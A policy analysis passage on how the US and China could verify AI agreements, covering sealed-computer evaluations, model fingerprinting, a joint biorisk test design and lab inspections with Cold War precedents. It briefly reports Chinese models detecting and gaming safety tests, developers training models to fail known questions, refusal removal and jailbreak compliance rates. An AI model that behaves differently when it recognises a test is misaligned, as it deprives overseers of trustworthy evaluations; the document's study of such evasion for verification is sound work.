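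Sampling could make even slow proofs practical. If a proof took a million times as much computing as the original answer, a company that proved one answer in a billion would need only 0.1 per cent more computing in total. But a company that cheated could expect to give about a billion false answers before inspectors happened to choose one of them.

A more efficient proof would still cover only the work the company declared, so inspectors would also need taps, sensors or an accurate count of the chips to look for undeclared jobs. And a proof that the company is using the tested model does not show that the test was any good. To judge that, the other country would need some way to query the model.

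## What access could each country give to its models?

The US government can already query many of China's best models without permission, because their developers publish the weights. The Chinese government has no such access to the leading American models. Any bargain over model access would start from that imbalance. The two governments could choose among five levels of access.

| Level of access | What it can establish | What it gives away |
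|---|---|---|
| Published test results | What the developer claims | Only what the developer chooses to reveal |
| Tests by the home government, shared with the other | What an official body is willing to vouch for | A little about that government's methods |
| Questions sent through an interface | How the service answers on the day | The model's answers, and the tester's questions |
| Testing in a sealed computer | How one particular file answers secret questions | Little beyond the agreed result, if the seal holds |
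| Examination of the weights | What the model can do once someone removes its safeguards | The model itself |

Published results are weak evidence because the developer picks the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model matched American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran a different set of tests in April and estimated that the model was about eight months behind.

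A home government can examine a model more closely than the public can. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced the first American testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US government could send China a summary of such tests, but China would have to trust that the results were reported accurately.

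With an interface, the tester reads the answers directly, but the developer receives the questions and may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models it examined.

Testers who hold the weights can also study the model's internal signals and train away its refusals, but they could keep a copy of the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's weights solely to keep test questions secret. Neither government would give a closed model's weights to the other.

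### Testing in a sealed computer

A sealed computer lets a tester evaluate a model without showing the developer the questions or the tester the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that Google DeepMind allowed two such tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. One tester was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, so a foreign government body has now tested a closed American model this way.

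The sealed computer uses confidential computing, and both sides first check its signed certificate. The company then sends in its encrypted weights, and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The computer runs the test only after both have approved the code, and it releases the result to whomever they agreed on. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or answers.

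Beijing would object to several parts of this arrangement. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the certificate. The privacy guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, and in the pilot both were American. Some of Google's code was also too hard to open for inspection, and the other tester, a nonprofit called AVERI, accepted this limit. Using a data centre in a third country would remove one of these worries, but the arrangement would still depend on American chips.

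The pilot model also ran on a single H100, but a frontier model needs many chips working together. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, because the encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computation. The US government is interested in the method too, and CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026.

### American tests of Chinese models

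CAISI does not need a sealed computer to test most Chinese models. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai could not see the questions or change the answers.

Chinese testers cannot do this with the best American models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of hacking, and Anthropic does not offer its models in China.

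The American advantage depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models' weights. In August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests, citing the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the United States would have to ask for access too, so it has some reason to bargain while it still has published weights to compare the answers with.

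The table gives one result from each of five assessments.

| Chinese model | Date of test or report | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | Answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Scored 44% on rewriting programs in another language | GPT-5.5: 78% |
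| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Scored 21% on building attacks on a browser's code engine | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of 32, on average, in an attack on a simulated company network | Best models: step 28.5 |

CAISI combines results like these into one score by a method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds were higher by a factor of

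10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Other testers and Chinese media measure a smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures can all be right, because the gap depends on the tests, and all good models get similar scores on easy ones. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but it did far worse than the American models at building attacks.

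CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But some of the tests are private, including the program-rewriting test, so DeepSeek cannot check them. The gap also appears on public tests that anyone can rerun, such as ExploitBench, the source of the browser result.

The comparison of safeguards is easier to criticise, because CAISI tested American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and Chinese models with no added filters. CAISI left filters off the Chinese models because a person who downloads the weights gets none. Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests, though, and CAISI acknowledges that testing it could give different results.

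Chinese officials also have grounds to doubt CAISI's neutrality as a tester. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick describing the first results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its duties include helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

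CAISI also measures political speech, and reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. China's filing tests check for the opposite fault, departure from the party's values. Neither government would accept the other's political questions in a joint test, so negotiators would do best to leave them out.

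China has published much less about American models, and no Chinese agency appears to have published anything like CAISI's series. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, has built tests for extreme risks and applied them to some American models, which it could access only through an interface. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. Chinese authorities began to build a safety benchmark in July 2026, but its stated concerns include data leaks and false answers, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

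### The copying dispute

American companies have a commercial reason to keep Chinese testers away from their interfaces. A developer can send another company's model many questions and train its own model on the answers. Companies often use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

In April 2026 a White House memorandum accused foreign actors of running secret distillation campaigns. It said the resulting models do not match the originals but can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes the claim that such models do not match the originals, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Some people allege that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.1 from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on a private test of finding and exploiting real security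 flaws.

The argument intensified after Kimi K3 came out in July. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recounts that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak hacking scores. Less training on hacking or less compute could also produce those scores, so test results alone will not establish whether one company copied another's model.

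The practical danger of an access agreement is that testers could use the model's answers as training data. A cap on the number of questions would help, since a few hundred answers about biology are worth far less to a competitor than unlimited use. A sealed computer could offer more protection by grading the answers internally and releasing only the score. In Google's pilot, AVERI's staff instead decrypted the answers and graded them.

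### Suspect software and dangerous questions

According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database has warned of what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the product. American officials have similar suspicions about Chinese systems, and CAISI's duties include checking them for backdoors. Whether or not the claim about Claude is true, this mutual suspicion means each government would probably write its own testing software from a shared written procedure.

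The test questions are also sensitive. A good weapons exam shows which steps its writers think an amateur would get stuck on, and the examiner may learn something new from a model that answers with its safeguards off. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of chemical, biological and nuclear abilities could leak security information to a partner. Singer proposes that the two countries discuss how to organise such testing without revealing the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge behind them.

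A country can share a method without sharing the secrets around it, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that these locks were simple enough to describe without exposing anything about the weapons. They consider shared protocols and verification methods among the most suitable subjects for cooperation between rivals. China could likewise read a draft guide from the American agency NIST on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous work. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

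### Is it the same model?

A test applies to one version of a model, which may not be the version the public uses, and a single name can cover several versions. GLM-5.2, for example, exists in a 16-bit form and a compressed 8-bit form. CAISI tested the 8-bit form because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a general weakness of safety claims, since a model's name does not specify exactly which system a claim is about.

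A cryptographic fingerprint identifies a model's exact weights. If anyone changes a single number in the weights, the fingerprint changes completely, and nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and might then switch to an unaudited model. If the company publishes a fingerprint during the audit, customers can catch the switch with the zero-knowledge proofs that Dong describes.

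Under a treaty, a company would have to register every version of a model it serves, because a compressed copy has a different fingerprint from the original. The weights file doesn't include the filters and standing instructions that surround a model, so the company should fingerprint those too and send a new fingerprint whenever it changes them.

Someone also has to check that the live service runs the fingerprinted model, because a match on a downloaded Chinese model does not show what Z.ai runs on its own servers. For a closed model, records from the chips could establish this.

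An easier check is to ask a verified copy and the live service the same questions and compare their answers. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) develops this method for programming assistants and treats the result as evidence about the company's claim, not proof of which weights are running. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that checks based only on answers or style are unreliable against realistic substitutions.

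Surprise audits would make it riskier for a company to substitute another model for the tested one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that a company publish its model's fingerprint and that an auditor then use the service like any other customer. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals their identity and demands proof of how the company produced it. The company can't reserve the tested model for inspectors, because it doesn't know who they are until it has answered. But Chinese auditors would first have to become customers, which American companies don't allow. Auditors from a third country could take their place.

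### A joint test for biological risk

Suppose a rule required the United States and China to check whether new models give amateurs expert help with dangerous pathogens. Each country would test its own models at home and send the other only the results.

1. Scientists from both countries agree in writing on what the test covers, how many attempts a model gets and how people grade the answers. Each country's experts then write 1,000 questions and keep them secret.
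2. Both countries try their questions on the same open-weight model and exchange the scores.
3. Before each test, the developer's government sends the other a fingerprint of the model and its settings, and a sealed fingerprint of its numbered list of questions.
4. The other government picks 200 of those numbers at random.
5. The home institute puts those 200 questions to the model and stores a full record.
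6. It sends back "pass" or "fail" and a fingerprint of the record, with random text added before sealing.

The trial on a shared model shows whether one country's exam is easier. If the model solves 50 per cent of the American questions and 70 per cent of the Chinese ones, its odds of solving a question are 1 on the American exam and 70/30, or 2.33, on the Chinese one. If a model must solve no more than 20 per cent of the American questions to pass, which is odds of 0.25, the equivalent limit on the Chinese exam is odds of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, or about 37 per cent. This calculation uses the same statistical model as CAISI's scores, and it works only if the questions within each exam are about equally hard. Several shared models would give a better estimate than one.

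Agreement on the details of testing would matter, because UK AISI reports from earlier joint tests that small changes in method can greatly affect results. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on ExploitBench in early July, and its joint assessment with the British scored the same model at 24 per cent two weeks later.

The hardest negotiation would probably be over whether to remove each model's safeguards before testing it. If testers removed them all, the most capable American models might fail first, since they tend to contain the most knowledge. If testers instead measured what an outsider could get out of each model, they would leave a closed American model's filters in place but train away a Chinese open-weight model's refusals, since outsiders can do the same. The second test fits the purpose of the rule better, but Beijing would notice that it favours American companies.

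Both governments could still doubt a pass. The fingerprint of the record shows only that nobody has altered the record since the test. The record could have been false from the start, or the institute could have let the developer see the questions. The developer could then train the model to do badly on exactly those questions, which is one reason *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) favours tests that hide their content from the developer.

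A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when they are being evaluated. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. Even an honest government would be unsure whether its own models behave the same way outside tests.

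Luck is a smaller problem. A model that would solve 25 per cent of such questions in the long run has about a 6 per cent chance of solving 20 per cent or fewer in a set of 200. But a government that could choose the lowest score from ten separate sets would have nearly an even chance of a false pass. The other side should therefore pick the questions, and only after the developer has fixed the model.

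A failing result would be more believable than a pass, since a government gains little by inventing one, but it would also reveal to the rival which company holds a model with dangerous knowledge. Some governments might delay a test to avoid revealing this, so the agreement could require a result within a fixed time after each fingerprint arrives.

If China reported that an open-weight model had passed a test, American testers could try their own questions on it within days. To make the checks reciprocal, the United States would have to let Chinese testers run a limited number of secret questions on the American model, inside a sealed computer that returns only the score.

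## What could a rival's inspectors learn inside an AI company?

To check a rule about research, inspectors would have to go where the research happens, because a test score from a sealed computer can't show what a company plans to build next or whether its AI systems are already designing their successors. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes the most intrusive way to do this, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, with broad physical access and read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see roughly what a company's head of security sees, but could not change anything.

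### How whole-lab inspection would work

Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, point out that AI companies already monitor themselves closely. Most record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and keep logs of their experiments. A company would give inspectors a login to these systems. The inspectors would start with the computing jobs that use the most chips and find out what each is for. They could also question staff and examine hardware. To look for hidden projects, they would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites.

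Inspectors with this access could enforce rules that they couldn't enforce with chip counts and danger tests alone. The main example is a limit on autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. A power sensor can show that a chip is running a finished model, but not what the model is doing. Inspectors who read the work logs could tell whether it is helping a customer or planning the company's next training run.

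Human inspectors could not read all of a company's records. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each write 2,000 words of messages and notes a day, or 10 million words in total. An inspector who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so 30 inspectors could read little more than a third of each day's messages and notes, and none of the code. Choussat and Khoja suggest that AI agents could search the records, either the company's own agents or outside ones that the inspectors trust. But a dishonest company could train its own agent to overlook violations, and an outside agent would read the company's most valuable code.

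### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspections would add little to the risk of leaks, because states can already steal AI companies' trade secrets. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and post breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign government can also bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. Choussat and Khoja are responding to sceptics of a slowdown, who argue that countries would refuse any checks that might leak trade secrets.

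The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, partly supports this argument. The Justice Department said Ding stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure (IANS, *US AI firms face growing spy threat*, 2026). A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August, a judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction but found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing. If a disorganised thief could take this much, a competent intelligence service could probably take more.

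A case at OpenAI suggests the opposite. In September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into a television in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) lists unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments among the topics discussed there. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who had no authority to attend those meetings. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, and prosecutors have not alleged that he worked for a foreign government. If the charge is true, an employee had to plant a recorder to learn things that a whole-lab inspector could read in the company's messages.

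The argument that inspectors would reveal little because AI companies already leak also undermines the case for sending inspectors. If Chinese spies could already read an American company's messages and code, Beijing could check compliance without sending anyone. Beijing needs inspectors only if its spies miss a lot, and inspectors would then learn a lot that the spies had not. A government with excellent spies might still want inspectors because it could use their evidence openly, but that doesn't make the additional exposure small.

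An agreement to slow development would reduce the harm from a stolen training method while it lasted, since neither country could openly use the method to build a model the agreement forbade. If the agreement collapsed, each country would still have whatever its inspectors remembered.

### What lawful access would add

| Subject | What theft may already provide | What continuous lawful access would add |
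|---|---|---|
| Staff | Names, job titles and perhaps a few informants | Who solves the hardest problems, who is unhappy and who is about to leave |
| Defences | Weak points found by trial and error | Where the alarms are, and which break-ins the company has noticed |
| Research | Documents from one moment | Which ideas failed, and what the company will try next |
| Stolen files | Material that may be outdated or deliberately false | A chance to compare it with the originals |

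Knowing who works on what inside the company would help a rival recruit informants. In a New York Times report summarised by IANS, a Google AI engineer describes meeting a woman at a New York gym who claimed to come from a small town near the engineer's childhood home. Google's security team later said the woman was most likely a spy, and one member of the team estimated that suspected approaches of this kind had nearly doubled in a year. Whoever planned the gym meeting had probably researched the engineer's background. Inspectors who could read staff messages would find similar details about thousands of people, along with their debts and quarrels.

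Access to the company's security records would be just as useful. If a Chinese intelligence service had planted ten pieces of spyware and the records listed three, the service would know that the other seven were still working. It could also stop using the methods that had failed.

An inspector who learns which research ideas a company is pursuing can save a rival time, even without copying a file. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 20 plausible ideas for improving its training, and testing each would occupy all its chips for a week. If an inspector noticed which two of them an American company had adopted, the laboratory could test only those, in two weeks instead of 20. This shortcut is worth more to the country with fewer chips. American inspectors in China would learn other valuable things, such as whether a company used smuggled chips or trained its model on answers from an American model.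 Washington could then sanction the company based on what it had shown the inspectors.

The inspectors would be vulnerable too. The host could follow them to learn what they suspected, recruit them, or show them a compliant site while the forbidden work went on elsewhere. Recruited inspectors could falsely report that the company was complying and reveal what their own government knew.

### Outside the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

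The INF Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence, but had no right to enter the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the first 24 Americans started at Votkinsk, near the Urals, on 2 July 1988, the same day 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah.

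Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20. Their first stages were similar, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Americans could weigh and measure the railcars leaving the plant and scan any that were large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

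Those eight openings were more likely to catch large violations than small ones. If 80 canisters left the plant in a year and one held a banned missile, inspectors opening eight at random would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten held banned missiles, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67 per cent.

Washington had decided against inspections at any time and place, so it could not rule out that the Soviet Union had hidden a few missiles. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms-control adviser, argued in a December 1987 speech (included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988) that hidden missiles would have little military value because the Soviet Union could not test them or train troops to use them without the United States noticing. This argument doesn't apply to AI, because a company can test and use a hidden model entirely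 inside a data centre.

A nurse on the American inspection team, whose letter the Federation of American Scientists quotes, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask for permission 24 hours before leaving, often did not get it, and always had an escort. The Soviet Defence Ministry hired young female language graduates to work at the site, while most of the American inspectors were men. At least half a dozen marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. There is no sign that any was a recruitment attempt, but AI companies that now advise staff not to drink alone in hotel bars would worry about such relationships.

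The worst dispute was over the American scanner. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about its data tapes, operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March they declined to let a missile be scanned, and its railcar sat in an American building for eight days. On 9 March they moved the missile out unscanned, and two more missiles also left unscanned. The Americans got one canister opened, and the US secretary of state protested. After experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, the two sides agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan.

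The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union and ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency DTRA. START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, kept American monitors at Votkinsk but did not allow the X-ray. Gate inspections worked because a missile has to leave its factory before an army can deploy it. The equivalent at a data centre would be to monitor the cables, which could reveal that a company was serving an untested model to the public, but not that a model was doing forbidden research inside.

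### The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories

Nuclear weapons scientists from the United States and China had much closer contact. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* by Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Los Alamos began hosting Chinese scientific delegations in 1978 but kept its sensitive facilities closed to them. China later let Americans into its weapons sites. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, visited the Lop Nur test site in 1982 and took rock samples home for analysis with his hosts' permission. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them with links to American intelligence analysis. What visitors learned about the depth and geology of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely, according to the American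 Foreign Service Association.

The lawful visits therefore gave the United States intelligence. China received less in return. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the US Department of Energy refused.

An AI company could still hide a training run at another site from inspectors with full access to its headquarters. In a similar case in October 1994, Hu Side, the head of China's nuclear weapons academy, received Hecker and four colleagues in Mianyang. The academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur that week without Hecker's knowledge.

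A formal exchange programme, which the State Department had approved that July, focused on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies and offices oversaw it. The programme held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998, it held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material.

By then an investigation into Chinese espionage was under way. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American warhead. In January 1999 a House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox completed a classified report on Chinese acquisition of American technology. The committee claimed that the exchanges made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists. In *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange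 Program*, Di Capua (1999) replies that the laboratories had recognised this risk from the start and taken precautions that the committee did not discuss.

Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. He and Di Capua both worked for laboratories under suspicion, so they had an interest in defending the exchanges. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which had less reason to favour either side, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The information let Chinese designers "focus down critical paths", much as the laboratory in the earlier example could skip 18 of its 20 ideas. The panel did not recommend ending scientific contacts, and noted that they might improve safety and help prevent the spread of weapons.

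The exchanges stopped anyway. A few years later, a Chinese general said they could resume only with a letter describing the past cooperation as "legal and mutually beneficial". The Bush administration would agree only to "legal". The weapons laboratories have never restored the programme.

A theft can end an agreement even if nobody proves that the inspectors were responsible. If an American model leaked while Chinese inspectors were working in San Francisco, many in Congress would blame them, even if the thief was a hacker elsewhere. A company should therefore keep a record of every file the inspectors open and every room they enter, which could help clear them or establish what they took.

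Suspicion can also fall on employees. Prosecutors held Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos, in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him, although Hecker considers his security violations egregious. Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies might reasonably fear that a friendly conversation with an inspector would make them suspects.

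### Spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

In Iraq, inspections became a channel for espionage. The United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify the destruction of Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq hid evidence and often knew where the inspectors were going. According to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum, UN officials suspected that Iraqi officials assigned to the UN were leaking the teams' movements. UNSCOM turned to American intelligence for help exposing the concealment.

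The Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. It gave UNSCOM's leaders the material about weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported that information gathered this way helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its illicit weapons and its president.

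In a separate operation, American technicians reportedly hid antennas in equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the antennas picked up messages, unrelated to UNSCOM's task, between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about the operation, and the White House declined to comment directly.

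Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying, barred its American staff and ended cooperation in October 1998. The inspectors left before the December air strikes and never returned, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Iraq had other reasons to obstruct them, so the spying alone may not explain why the inspections collapsed. The inspections had still achieved a great deal. A UN review panel concluded in 1999 that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes no longer existed.

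Evidence of a violation and an AI company's most valuable secrets may sit in the same code repository, so an inspector looking for the evidence will come across the secrets too. American officials described the same problem with inspections in Baghdad. Iraq had lost a war, though, and could not demand inspections in return, whereas China could expel American inspectors and bring its own home.

### What each safeguard would cost

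Companies could use managed access to hide what inspectors don't need to see, but that would not control who the inspectors were or how they used what they did see. Other safeguards could reduce these risks, though each would also make cheating harder to detect. Panda warns against designing verification around the worst case, and a system that removed every risk of espionage would probably detect very little cheating.

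**Vetting and refusal.** Each government could see the inspectors' names in advance and reject some of them. This would exclude known intelligence officers, but a host could also reject the people most likely to find a violation. The most expert inspectors are often also the most dangerous to the host. According to their chief, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet inspectors sent to American sites were mainly missile specialists. The best AI inspectors would be people who had built frontier models, and they would also understand the most valuable secrets. A limit on refusals would help. If a host could reject only ten names from a list of 50, the other side would keep 40 inspectors, though it might lose its ten best. Vetting also can't detect an inspector who decides to spy only after arriving.

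An escort can keep inspectors out of unrelated rooms and away from staff who might be open to recruitment. But the host learns where the inspectors go and what interests them, and employees are less likely to report a violation with an official beside them. If inspectors must give a day's notice, as at Votkinsk, a company has a day to move files or stop a job. Inspectors could recover some surprise by choosing the room only after they arrive.

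If inspectors could use only agreed equipment, both sides could examine every device in advance and keep spare copies for comparison, which would make hidden antennas much riskier to install. But inspectors would have no tool to detect a violation that the negotiators had not foreseen. A dispute over a device could also leave a gap in the record. The scanner dispute at Votkinsk took most of a month to resolve, and in 30 days about 39,000 B200 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency assumed earlier.

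**Information barriers.** A program inside the company could search the records and give inspectors only a yes or no. It might check whether any model had gone on sale without an agreed danger test. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors may ask whatever they like, since 20 of them are enough to pick out one value from a million, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions and limit their number. Inspectors would then be unable to spot something odd and follow it up, and they would have to trust both the program and the records it searched. A rule against letting AI run research would be especially hard to check this way, because someone has to judge how much of the work people did.

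**Inspectors from third countries.** The UN panel on Iraq recommended using UN employees where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. For AI, inspectors from third countries could report only agreed findings, as the neutral expert suggested earlier would do with the evaluators' evidence. American and Chinese officials would then have to rely on outsiders to judge whether their main rival was cheating. Few people outside the two countries have built frontier models, and those few may have worked for one of the companies under inspection.

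Inspectors could examine the machines in data centres and the records of chip use, but stay out of research offices and staff messages. The company would then reveal much less about its people and future plans. Under the imagined rule on danger tests, inspectors would lose fairly little assurance, because they could still compare the model in use with the one that passed, and the company could hand over the test records separately. They would lose far more under a limit on autonomous AI research. Inspectors could learn from chip records that a company used a third of its computing for its own AI agents, but they would need the work logs to learn whether those agents were maintaining payroll software or designing the next model.

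## Does an open society reveal more than a closed one?

An official in Beijing might find in a newspaper, a court file or a former employee's blog what a Chinese inspector could not learn inside an American AI company. An American official studying a Chinese company has fewer such sources. Americans worry that an agreement giving both countries' inspectors identical rights would leave Beijing better informed than Washington.

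Write *f* for the chance that formal checks expose a violation within a year, and *b* for the chance that anything else does, from a press report to a spy. If the two are independent, the overall chance of detection is

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*).

Identical inspection rights might make *f* about the same in both countries. But if *b* is higher in the United States, an American violation is still more likely to be discovered than a Chinese one, so Beijing has less reason than Washington to fear detection.

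A closed country also gives up more secrets in the same inspection, because the inspecting government knew less about it beforehand. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet officials could already learn much about American bases from maps and newspapers, while the Americans knew little about Soviet ones. The Soviet government rejected the plan as espionage. The Chinese government could reason the same way about inspections of its AI laboratories.

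### What each country reveals without inspectors

American data centres generate public records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that local governments typically post building permits online. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a company normally needs a permit stating how many it will install and how powerful they are. Permit applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. For one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from a photograph of its cooling towers, and a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

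Epoch AI's data centre database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, even though Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad to balance the list. Chinese local governments publish some information too. In September 2026 one announced that a new building at Huawei's Horinger site had completed its acceptance filing, and Epoch AI used the notice to estimate that the building would open in December.

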